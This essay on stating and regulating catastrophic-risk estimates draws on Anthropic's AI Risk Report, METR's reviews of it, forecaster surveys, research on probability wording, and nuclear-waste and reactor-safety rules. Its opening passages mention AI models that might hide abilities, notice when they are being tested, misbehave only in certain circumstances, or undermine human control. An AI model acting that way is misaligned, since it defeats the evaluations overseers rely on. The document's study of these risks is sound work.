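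Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four limitations of the assessment. The models might have stronger hidden abilities, or notice more often that they are being tested, than the company believes. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Some kinds of misbehaviour that appear only in particular circumstances might be more harmful, and harder to find, than the company expects.

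All four surprises would raise the estimate. A rating of "low" can still be sound if each surprise is unlikely and the rating already allows for it. The estimate should then fall slightly whenever a good test finds no such surprise. A regulator would want to know how likely each surprise is and how far it would move the rating.

Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk from the company's models as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods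 would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing.

The reason for a risk estimate matters more to a regulator than the estimate itself. An estimate that is low because a model can't do much harm may be unlikely to move much for that model, but it gives little reassurance about the next one. For example, an adviser might put the risk from today's model at 1% and see a 20% chance that its successor will have abilities that raise the risk to 21%. If the risk otherwise stays at 1%, the adviser's estimate for the successor should already be 5%. A minister who takes the 1% as a guide to next year would turn down a safeguard that is worth buying at 5%.

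The successor's risk has the same two possible values as in the earlier example, so waiting to test it before buying the safeguard could again be worth up to 16 units. But that requires tests that can tell a 1% risk from a 21% risk. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

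These abilities can change between one committee meeting and the next. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the figure for Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

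Uncertainty remained even after a review with more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up its own development, draws on extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, the researchers had more reliable evidence but still a wide range of reasonable opinion.

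Experience with a model after its release can also change an estimate. In its earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Such a record should lower an estimate more when a dangerous model would be likely to cause a major incident that soon. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a harmless one never causes a major incident. A clean record in the first weeks lowers the 5% to about 0.5% if a dangerous model would have a 90% chance of causing a major incident in that time, but only to about 4.5% if it would have a 10% chance.

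Nobody has good figures for how far an estimate could move. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to confidently limit the risk even over months. When an estimate relies on the models' limited ability, an adviser should therefore say what would make it out of date, as in "1% for models released by July, to be revised when a model passes this test".

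### How far forecasters have moved

A statement of an estimate's resilience is a forecast, and you can check it by asking the same people again. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated its question about AI's likely impact, about a quarter of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times had changed their answers by more than a full level, 15% up and 11% down, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

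The superforecasters' mean rose by 0.39 of a level, nearly twice the experts' 0.2, while the public's rose by 0.07. The public's small shift is weak evidence that its opinion was the most resilient in any useful sense, because people who pay little attention to new evidence also give steady answers.

The experts' mean rose only slightly, but the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

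The upward drift doesn't prove that the first forecasts were poor. Before any news arrives, a good forecaster should expect upward and downward revisions to balance on average, but these forecasters all saw the same nine months of news, which could have moved them all in the same direction. If a panel kept moving in the same direction from survey to survey, as forecasts of when AI will match humans have sometimes done, an adviser should suspect that its members were reacting too slowly and adjust for the trend.

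Some of the individual changes are probably noise from people who had forgotten their first answer or never held a firm view. Repeating the question after a week, before much news had arrived, would show how much of the change is noise. Panels could also ask members to predict how far their own answers will move. Lewis suggests tracking the accuracy of such predictions. This is much more practical than scoring a forecast for 2100, because it takes nine months instead of decades.

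These movements are in levels of technological importance, so they can't be converted into percentage points of catastrophic risk. The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress are more useful, because they show how far one piece of news should move the risk estimate. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A minister who accepts those figures and thinks rapid progress is 25% likely should put the risk at 4% today and expect to revise it to 2% or 10% in 2030.

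Buying the safeguard now costs 30 units. Waiting until 2030 has an expected cost of 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 30, or 22.5 units, which saves 7.5. But the median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% in the rapid scenario. Going unprotected until then adds about 2.5 units to the cost of waiting, which reduces the saving to about 5. The saving disappears if a safeguard bought in 2030 would come too late to work.

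## Choose words, numbers and charts that readers understand

Lina Khan considered herself an optimist for putting the chance of AI doom at 15%. But if doom meant the 1,000-unit loss, her estimate would imply an expected loss of 150 units, five times the price of the safeguard.

Whether 15% sounds reassuring depends on what the reader compares it with, and a minister who reads the word "optimist" learns only that Khan thought others were more pessimistic. Three-quarters of the published answers from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security were 14% or higher, so 15% would have been a fairly low estimate there. But it is about forty times the median superforecaster's 0.38% estimate of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament.

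An adviser can give readers a more useful comparison by putting the break-even probability next to the estimate, as in "15%, five times the 3% at which the safeguard becomes worth its price".

### Words for small chances

Advisers tend to prefer words such as "unlikely", but the people they advise mostly prefer numbers. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, favours numbers. It reports that one person typically uses no more than ten probability phrases, and that readers take phrases meant for chances below 10% to mean much higher chances. In one study it cites, people overestimated a 2 in 100 chance of a drug's side effects when they saw it only in words. A minister who took a phrase meant as 2% to mean 5% would buy the 30-unit safeguard by mistake.

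Professionals misread these phrases too. For some physicians, "possible" spanned 63 percentage points. Dhami and Mandel also report that security practitioners, like the public, read high probabilities as lower than the writer intended and low ones as higher.

Much of the evidence for this pull towards the middle comes from studies of how people read reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, tested how the public read probability statements in the panel's 2007 report, and later tested readers in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the panel's probability terms as closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. "Very likely", which the panel uses for chances above 90%, therefore sounds less certain than intended, and "very unlikely" makes an event sound more probable than intended.

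Printing the numerical range beside the word helped in every country. Fordham University reports that the range doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words, the ones a report on rare catastrophes would use. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even with the numbers, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the panel's definitions. Budescu suggested to them that some readers couldn't set aside their own opinion of how likely the event was. In another test cited by Dhami and Mandel, numbers in brackets raised agreement with the panel's definitions from 28% to 54%.

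The number has to be in the sentence itself. Only about half of participants looked at the definitions when researchers put them in a separate table or in a note that appeared when readers hovered over the word.

The printed range can also be narrower than the word's official definition. Budescu (2016) advised the climate panel to let its authors write "likely (65–75%)" where the data justify it, even if "likely" normally covers 60–85%. If the evidence supported it, "very unlikely (1–2%)" would settle the safeguard decision, which "very unlikely (0–10%)" leaves open. The evidence for adding numbers to the climate panel's words comes from tests on the public.

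Phrasing also affects which outcome readers think about. "There is a small chance of a catastrophe" makes them think of it happening, while "a catastrophe is unlikely" makes them think of it not happening, though they may attach similar numbers to both. In research on intelligence analysis, readers assigned higher numbers to low-probability phrases when the phrases described failure rather than success. An adviser who writes that a safeguard is "unlikely to fail" may therefore convey a greater chance of failure than intended. Giving a number, as in "We estimate a 2% chance of failure", avoids most of this problem.

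### Do numbers make officials too bold?

Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers for fear of sounding too sure. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq said that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about AI forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that people are strongly biased towards treating a quantified risk as more valid than one described in words.

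Readers who saw percentages supported action less, on average, than those who saw words in a test by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. The test examined whether numbers might create false assurance and make officials too willing to act. Readers rated their support for fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to foreign security forces on a seven-point scale. Some, chosen at random, saw the chances in the agencies' standard words, and the rest saw equivalent percentages, such as 65% for "likely". The table shows how much lower average support was among those who saw percentages.

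| Readers | Hostage rescue with middling odds | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1,458 people recruited online | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 208 officials at the National War College | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 199 officials at Air University | 0.81 | Saw only the rescue |

Numbers made readers in all three groups more cautious about the rescue. The War College officials' result alone could be due to chance, because it was the only clear effect among that group's nine comparisons, and the group's overall difference of 0.10 could easily be chance. But the Air University officials read the same scenario and reacted almost as strongly. The Air University officials' support for waiting for more information also rose, from 3.14 to 4.11.

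Readers who saw "likely" were keener on the rescue than those who saw "65%". Misreading the word doesn't seem to explain this, because readers who took "likely" to mean something closer to 50% should have been less keen. Perhaps the percentage draws attention to the 35% chance that the hostages are somewhere else.

An official can think that "65%" looks scientific and still dislike the odds, so the experiment doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. It is also weak evidence of which way numbers would shift a decision on AI. A cautious official would hold back from a hostage rescue, but might respond to a possible catastrophe either by buying the safeguard at once or by waiting for a better study. The probabilities that the hostages were present ranged from 50% to 80%, far above most expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

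Answering in percentages did make people more overconfident than choosing from a list of words. Friedman and colleagues found this in a second experiment, in which the War College officials and 1,561 people recruited online judged the chances that statements about foreign affairs were true, for example that Russia's economy grew in 2014. The effect was larger among people who were poor judges to begin with.

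Forecasters' overconfidence is a reason to train them, but it doesn't justify withholding their numbers from ministers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training reduced overconfidence. An organisation that collects AI forecasts from its own staff could easily make time for similar training.

Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that the officials in the study were overconfident, whether civilian or military, American or foreign, and that they share these biases with the general public. This makes it more plausible that officials also react to wording as the public does. But being too sure of your own estimate is different from misreading someone else's, so experiments on the public remain weaker evidence about ministers.

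### What confidence statements change

In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment, confidence statements affected both officials' support for action and their wish for more information. Disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more both clearly affected support for action. The effect of reliable evidence on that support narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Reliability mattered most when officials judged how hard the decision would be to defend to the public.

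The officials received plain statements, for example that the analysts had "little reliable evidence" or that there was "significant disagreement among them", with no special instruction in interpreting them. An adviser can write similar sentences without first explaining the theory of confidence. The experiment didn't compare these statements with the bare label "low confidence", so we can't conclude from it that they work better, but they are at least less ambiguous.

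A confidence statement is unlikely to overcome strong views about the policy. Average support ranged from 2.7 out of 7 for restricting air travel after a reported terrorist plot to 4.9 for the hostage rescue. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn that a survey can't establish how large the effects would be in a real decision, with its other pressures.

### Will a range cost the adviser trust?

Advisers sometimes leave out a range because they fear readers will think less of them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in the UK, that tested whether admitting uncertainty has this effect.

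In the first, people read an official figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and others a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

The next table combines the first four experiments. It shows the change, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

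| Reader's judgement | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range made readers trust the number somewhat less, which is reasonable, and had almost no effect on their opinion of whoever produced it. A verbal caveat reduced trust in both the number and its producer more, perhaps because readers could imagine an error of any size.

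In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of an unemployment article on the BBC News website answered questions about it. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly more uncertain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. Adding only the word "estimated" made no detectable difference to how uncertain readers thought the figure was, so the word alone doesn't work as a warning.

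Later experiments on COVID-19 statistics mostly agree. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries. Giving a range lowered trust in a hospitalisation rate by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. The range had no clear effect on trust in the source. But one earlier study they cite found that people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths, instead of a single number, expressed less trust in scientists generally.

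People might trust forecasts less than statistics about the present, so Kerr and colleagues also showed 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. People thought the forecast was more uncertain but didn't trust it less. Adding a range had no significant effect on trust in either figure.

All of these results on trust come from studies of the public, and the experiments used figures unlike an AI risk estimate. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* points out that van der Bles and colleagues didn't test probabilities that express a belief. An unemployment figure comes from a survey with a known margin of error, and a forecast of next week's deaths can be compared with the actual count. Nobody can check an AI risk estimate in either way. A reader might reasonably accept a range from a statistical office and still distrust one from a panel of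 forecasters.

The ranges in the experiments were also much narrower. The forecast of daily deaths ran from 371 to 1,081, a factor of three, while a range of 0.1% to 20% for an AI catastrophe spans a factor of 200. The results support printing a range, but readers may not stay as calm about one that wide.

### Do readers take in the range?

A range that doesn't reduce trust may also have little effect on what readers believe. In Kerr and colleagues' UK study, people who saw the range of 371 to 1,081 deaths rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only the central figure did. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of their unemployment range, readers' ratings of its uncertainty hardly changed.

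Readers may not know whether a range is wide. An adviser can explain what the range means for the decision: "Our best estimate is 2%, but the range runs from 0.1% to 20%, so we can't tell from the evidence whether the safeguard is worth buying." This wording is reasonable, but these experiments didn't test it.

Some evidence supports giving the best estimate along with the range. In the third of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, people read about a fall in unemployment. Adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000 to the best estimate of 116,000 didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving the range alone reduced trust by about half a point out of seven. Dhami and Mandel add that people reading about food safety preferred single values to ranges, and that some policymakers have asked for single values. The best estimate should therefore come first, with the range straight after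 it so that officials who want one number also see the range.

Including a best estimate also leaves readers less room to interpret a range to fit their existing beliefs. American research cited by van der Bles and colleagues found that people's prior beliefs about climate change and gun laws influenced where in an ambiguous range they thought the likely values lay. If a report gives only "0.1% to 20%", an opponent of regulation could treat 0.1% as the realistic figure and a campaigner for it could choose 20%, without either misquoting the report.

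Van der Bles and colleagues looked for a similar effect with migration statistics. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to a range as everyone else did. The two findings are compatible because the American research examined where readers think the truth lies, while the British experiment measured how much they trust the number and gave a central figure with each range. If most of the experts' answers are near the bottom of a range, the adviser should say so, for example "0.1% to 20%, with most answers below 3%". Here too, the evidence comes from the public.

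### Frequencies and common denominators

Small probabilities are easiest to compare when they have the same denominator. The biosecurity experts' median forecast of the yearly risk of a major epidemic fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed two safeguards were in place. A briefing could describe this as a fall from 12.5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, which readers can compare by subtracting. If it used 1 in 80 and 1 in 250 instead, the smaller risk would have the larger number, and readers would have to divide to see how far the risk had fallen.

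Saying that the safeguards "cut the risk by two-thirds" would be correct but would leave out how large the risk was to begin with. A fall from 1.25 in a million to 0.4 in a million is also a cut of two-thirds, and would hardly be worth paying for.

A denominator of 1,000 suits the running example because a risk of 20 in 1,000 means an expected loss of 20 units, which the minister can compare directly with the safeguard's price of 30. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the adviser should explain what the 1,000 cases are, for instance "if we faced 1,000 situations with evidence like this, we would expect a catastrophe in 20".

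Rewording a question moved the public's estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. This tested how people produce estimates, not how they read them, but it is a reason for caution about changing the format between the survey and the briefing. If forecasters answered in percentages, the briefing should print those percentages and put any conversion beside them.

### Logarithmic scales, dots and error bars

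Suppose an adviser charts the five forecasts of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 30%. On an ordinary ten-centimetre axis from 0% to 100%, the lowest three forecasts and the 3% threshold all fall within the first three millimetres. A logarithmic axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, separates them clearly.

But a logarithmic axis distorts differences in expected loss. It makes the step from 0.1% to 0.5% look larger than the step from 10% to 30%, although the first adds 4 units to the expected loss and the second adds 200. A logarithmic chart therefore suits a discussion of how far experts disagree, and a chart of expected losses on an ordinary scale suits a spending decision. Either chart should show the 3% threshold as a line. A logarithmic axis also cannot show zero, so the adviser must state how many forecasters answered zero, as at least one in twenty of the AI researchers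 in the 2023 survey did.

An error bar is a line between the two ends of a range. For these five forecasts, it would run from 0.1% to 30%, and on an ordinary scale its middle would be at about 15%, which is not close to any of the forecasts. Plotting one dot for each forecaster takes no more space and lets the minister see that two forecasts are above the threshold and three are below it.

Dots can also represent the probability of different losses, with each of 100 dots standing for a 1% chance. This works well for ordinary outcomes but badly for a heavy tail. In the lognormal example, the dot for the worst 1% of outcomes would represent 49% of the mean loss, so the adviser should label it with the average loss across those outcomes. For a probability of one in a million, a sentence is better than a chart of dots.

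The argument for these charts is based on arithmetic, but a logically sound chart can still confuse people. Many officials rarely see a logarithmic axis, so an adviser who uses one should print the percentage beside each point.

### Try the wording on readers first

We can't be sure from experiments about unemployment and hostage rescues how ministers will read an AI estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is closer in subject. It reports a survey of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median attendee put the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 70%.

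Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. People also became more confident in their estimates, and those who raised their estimates more tended to gain more confidence.

The survey can't show which part of the event changed people's minds, or whether stating the risk differently would have mattered, because it had no comparison group and the audience heard a talk, a conversation and answers to questions. It suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade than experts. Many ministers will be newcomers to AI risk, so the first briefing they read may influence them heavily.

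An adviser can test two versions of a briefing by giving each to a random half of a group of officials. Each official would write down the probability they think the briefing gives and whether they would buy the 30-unit safeguard. If one version misleads 30% of readers and the other 10%, a test with about 60 readers per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only a dozen officials are available, the adviser could ask each one to explain the estimate in their own words, which should at least reveal the worst misunderstandings.

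## Learn from rules that fixed a statistic: nuclear safety, earthquakes and banking

A regulator can't change a statistic written into a rule as easily as an adviser can reword a confusing briefing, because companies design to the rule and opponents challenge it in court. Current AI laws mostly don't specify which statistic to use, but regulators of nuclear waste, reactors and banks have all had to choose one, often after seeing which choice would allow the organizations they regulate to comply.

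### A million-year limit for nuclear waste

In 1987 the US Congress made Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, the only candidate site for burying the country's most radioactive waste. The law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit the radiation dose that a nearby resident could receive, and the limit had to be "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. In 2001 EPA chose 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources, and applied it for 10,000 years. A federal court threw out the cutoff in 2004 because the Academy had found no scientific basis for it and had advised that the rule cover the time of greatest risk, which might be hundreds of thousands of years away.

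Nobody can measure such a dose. The Department of Energy, which would have built the repository, ran a computer model hundreds of times with different assumptions about corrosion, groundwater and other uncertain factors, and got a different dose each time. The rule therefore had to specify which summary of the runs must stay below the limit. EPA's proposed *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005) kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and applied it to the mean. From 10,000 to one million years, the limit would be 350 millirem and apply to the median.

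EPA argued that a few runs with very high doses could dominate the mean, and that such unlikely results shouldn't have "undue influence" on the decision. It also worried about pessimism in the model, because analysts who are unsure of a value often choose a cautious one, and a series of cautious choices can compound into a very high dose. In the department's projections of early volcanic activity or drilling into the repository, the mean sometimes exceeded the 95th percentile, which EPA thought was too high to represent the runs as a whole.

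EPA also considered the geometric mean but rejected it because very small values affect it strongly. If the waste containers never leak, a computer may calculate a dose of 10^-20 millirem, which is physically meaningless but can pull the geometric mean down sharply. Very small values have the same effect when someone pools AI forecasts with a geometric mean.

### "Statistical gerrymandering"

The State of Nevada (2005), which had fought the earlier rule in court, called the switch to the median "statistical gerrymandering". According to its comments, the department's models gave a mean peak dose about three times the median. A limit of 350 millirem on the median would therefore allow a mean of about 1,000 millirem, almost seventy times the limit for the first 10,000 years. The site would pass even though about 42% of the model runs appeared to exceed 350 millirem.

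Nevada illustrated the problem with a city that models its flood defences against five storms and predicts 0, 1, 4, 45 and 650 deaths. The median is 4, which engineers might accept, but the mean is 140. In a more extreme example, the repository kills everyone nearby in 149 of 300 model runs, yet it would pass the median test because doses stay below 350 millirem in the other 151.

These examples assume that every storm or run is equally likely, and Nevada argued that this was broadly true of the department's model. The model samples its assumptions in proportion to their probability, so an unlikely assumption already appears in few runs. Giving a run less weight because its dose is high would discount it twice.

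Nevada also argued that if the department's assumptions were too pessimistic, the department should correct them and EPA should leave the standard alone. Correcting the assumptions is a better remedy than using the median, which only partly protects against pessimism. If every run assumes that the containers corrode too fast, the median will be too high as well.

Arjun Makhijani and Brice Smith of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research found that EPA's point about the 95th percentile didn't hold for the periods that mattered most (*Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency’s Proposed Rule*, 2005). Over a million years, the peak 95th-percentile dose was more than four times the peak mean. They put the 95th percentile at about 2 rem (2,000 millirem), though they inferred this from official estimates made in the mid-1990s. They thought there was a strong case for testing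 the repository against the 95th or 99th percentile.

That figure means that, according to the model, there is a 5% chance that the dose to the resident in question would exceed 2,000 millirem. As Makhijani and Smith acknowledge, it doesn't mean that 5% of residents would receive such a dose.

EPA's history made its choice of the median look suspicious. In 1999 it proposed using the mean or the median, whichever was higher, and in 2001 it settled on the mean. In 2005 it wrote that the Academy hadn't specified a statistic, although the Academy's report recommends comparing "the mean values of calculations" with the standard. State of Nevada officials also said the department's models gave a median peak dose of around 300 millirem, just below the proposed limit.

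EPA separately explained the 350 millirem limit as the difference between natural radiation in Amargosa Valley, near the site, and in Colorado, where people live with more. The limit's closeness to the projected dose may have been a coincidence, but EPA couldn't easily prove that, because it chose both the limit and the statistic after the department published its projections.

### Which change mattered?

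The final rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered the later limit to 100 millirem and applied it to the arithmetic mean. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would have licensed the repository, adopted both changes in its *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009).

EPA justified the two changes separately. It chose 100 millirem because international bodies and many countries already used that figure as their overall limit for public exposure. It chose the mean because this was "straightforward and clearly consistent with" the Academy's recommendation, as the law required. In giving that reason, EPA didn't say that its statistical arguments for the median had been wrong. The rule is therefore a good precedent for following expert advice that the law makes binding, but weak evidence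 that the mean is the better statistic.

If the mean dose is three times the median, as Nevada calculated, each change can be measured by the highest mean dose that would still pass.

| Limit and statistic | Highest mean dose allowed (millirem a year) |
|---|---|
| 350, median (proposed) | 1,050 |
| 350, mean | 350 |
| 100, median | 300 |
| 100, mean (final) | 100 |

Changing the statistic alone would have made the rule three times as strict, and changing the limit alone, three and a half times. Together, the two changes made it about ten times as strict. But the factor of three depends on the model. By 2008 the department's runs had a mean peak dose of 3.8 millirem and a median of 2.2, so switching statistics would have mattered less.

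Whether either change would have stopped the repository also depends on the model. Rechard, of Sandia National Laboratories, reports in *Changes in Dose Performance Measures as Modeling Progressed* that the projected peak mean dose fell from 490 millirem in the department's 2000 assessment to 150 in 2002 and 2 in the 2008 licence application. The next table applies the four possible rules to these projections. For 2000 and 2002, it assumes that the median was a third of the mean, close to the ratio Makhijani and Smith read off the department's 2002 graphs.

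| Projection | 350, median | 350, mean | 100, median | 100, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 2002 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 2008 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Either change alone would have failed the site under the 2000 projection, but it would have taken both under the 2002 projection. (Nevada's median of around 300 millirem is higher than Rechard's figures suggest for either year, but it gives the same results as the 2000 row.) Under the 2008 projection, the site would have passed even with both changes, since even the 95th percentile was 8.3 millirem, below the 15-millirem limit that Nevada wanted to extend to the whole period.

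Part of the early fall came from replacing deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which EPA had been right to worry about. Rechard explains that the 2002 assessment assumed slower corrosion of the containers and a lower solubility for neptunium, the element that dominated the dose. The revisions between 2000 and 2002 cut the mean peak dose by a factor of about three, roughly the same factor that separates the mean from the median.

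The stricter rule also came after the results. The department applied for its licence in June 2008, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Safety of a Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2008) described the estimated doses in the distant future as "a small fraction" of the proposed limits. EPA published the final rule four months later. By then the stricter rule placed little burden on the department, though this doesn't show that EPA tightened it because the site would pass. Nevada still challenged the rule in court, according to the NRC staff paper *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (Borchardt, 2008). The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, and NRC never licensed the repository.

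### What "use the mean" leaves open

Even a rule that specifies the mean can leave room for argument over what to average. Suppose one model run has a dose of 10 millirem in the year 200,000 and another has 10 millirem in the year 600,000, with no dose at other times. Averaging the two runs year by year gives a peak of 5 millirem, while averaging their highest doses gives 10. For Yucca Mountain in 2008, the first method gave 2.0 millirem and the second gave 3.8. The rule uses the first, which gives a lower figure because the runs peak at different times.

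The mean also depends on which events the analyst includes. EPA let the department ignore any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year, or about 1% over a million years. Published estimates of the yearly chance that a volcano would disrupt the repository ranged from 1 in a million to about 1 in 2 billion, so the cutoff fell inside the range. In a companion analysis to the 2008 application, which used less pessimistic assumptions, molten rock entering the repository accounted for the entire peak dose. Rechard notes that this event was close to being excluded. A slightly higher cutoff could have excluded it even if the rule still used the mean.

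A rule for AI would face both problems. If a regulator limited the mean yearly damage from a model, it would need to specify whether developers must include scenarios such as the theft of the model's weights, and whether the limit applies to each year or to the worst year in each simulation. Settling both points before a developer submits its estimates would make it harder for either side to adjust the rule to fit them.

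### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC had learned thirty years earlier that a poor summary can discredit a large body of technical work. In 1975 it published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, which estimated the risk of severe accidents at American nuclear power plants. The study's median estimate for a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The executive summary charted the risk from 100 reactors alongside the risks from fires, air crashes, dam failures and other disasters. It drew the nuclear risk as a single line, far below most of the others. The lines did not show how uncertain the estimates were. A note under the chart gave the uncertainty as a factor of five in either direction for probabilities and a factor of four for consequences.

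The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The group supported the study's general method and wanted regulators to use that method more. But it called the executive summary a poor description of the study and said people had misused the summary in debates about reactor safety.

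In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

Understating the uncertainty distorts a mean more than a median. Suppose the core-melt probability has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 in 20,000, and that dividing and multiplying the median by the factor of five gives the 5th and 95th percentiles. The mean is then 1.6 times the median, or about 1 in 12,400. If the right factor is twenty, the median is unchanged but the mean rises to about 1 in 3,800. So even if the published median was right, the Lewis group's criticism could imply that the mean probability of a core melt was several times higher than readers would have thought.

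NRC's safety goals, adopted in 1986, use means. Under these goals, an accident at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident, and a similar goal applies to cancer. NRC explained that means were customary in cost-benefit analysis and correct for comparing risks of death. Death rates from car crashes and fires are averages, so comparing them with a median nuclear risk would favour the reactor whenever the nuclear estimate is skewed upwards. NRC added that using the mean did not remove the need to understand the uncertainty.

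If AI regulators limit the mean, companies will have a reason to report less uncertainty, because an analyst who honestly widens the error bands may push the mean over the limit. Some companies will respond by doing more research, and others by being less candid. The regulator therefore needs someone independent to check the width of the distribution as well as its centre, as the Lewis group did.

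### Mean earthquake hazard or a fractile

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how often the ground will shake harder than a given level. Geologists have competing models of faults and of how shaking spreads, so hazard analysts combine them in a "logic tree", which gives each model a weight. This produces a set of hazard curves, each showing the yearly chance of exceeding each level of shaking. The engineers can design for the weighted mean of the curves or for a fractile (quantile), such as the median or the 85th percentile.

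In this invented example, nine of ten equally weighted models agree. The table shows how many times shaking would exceed each level, on average, in 10,000 years.

| Shaking | Nine models | Tenth model | Median | Mean | Tenth model's share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10 | 40 | 10 | 13 | 31% |
| Strong | 1 | 20 | 1 | 2.9 | 69% |
| Extreme | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.09 | 92% |

If the rule requires a plant to withstand shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years, using the median means designing for strong shaking. Using the mean means designing for slightly more than extreme shaking, almost entirely because of the tenth model. That model affects the mean more at higher levels of shaking because the other nine predict that such shaking hardly ever happens. The 85th percentile, which sounds cautious, gives the same answer as the median because it still falls among the nine models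 that agree.

Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro argued for using the mean in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, part of a 2005 exchange in the journal *Earthquake Spectra*. Combining a mean hazard curve with a building's chance of failing at each level of shaking gives the building's overall chance of failure. The owner can then compare the cost of strengthening the building with the expected loss. The mean also rises when scientists are less certain. In the table, an engineer who thinks the tenth model has a 10% chance of being right should expect extreme shaking about once in 10,000 years, and a median of 0.1 would be misleading.

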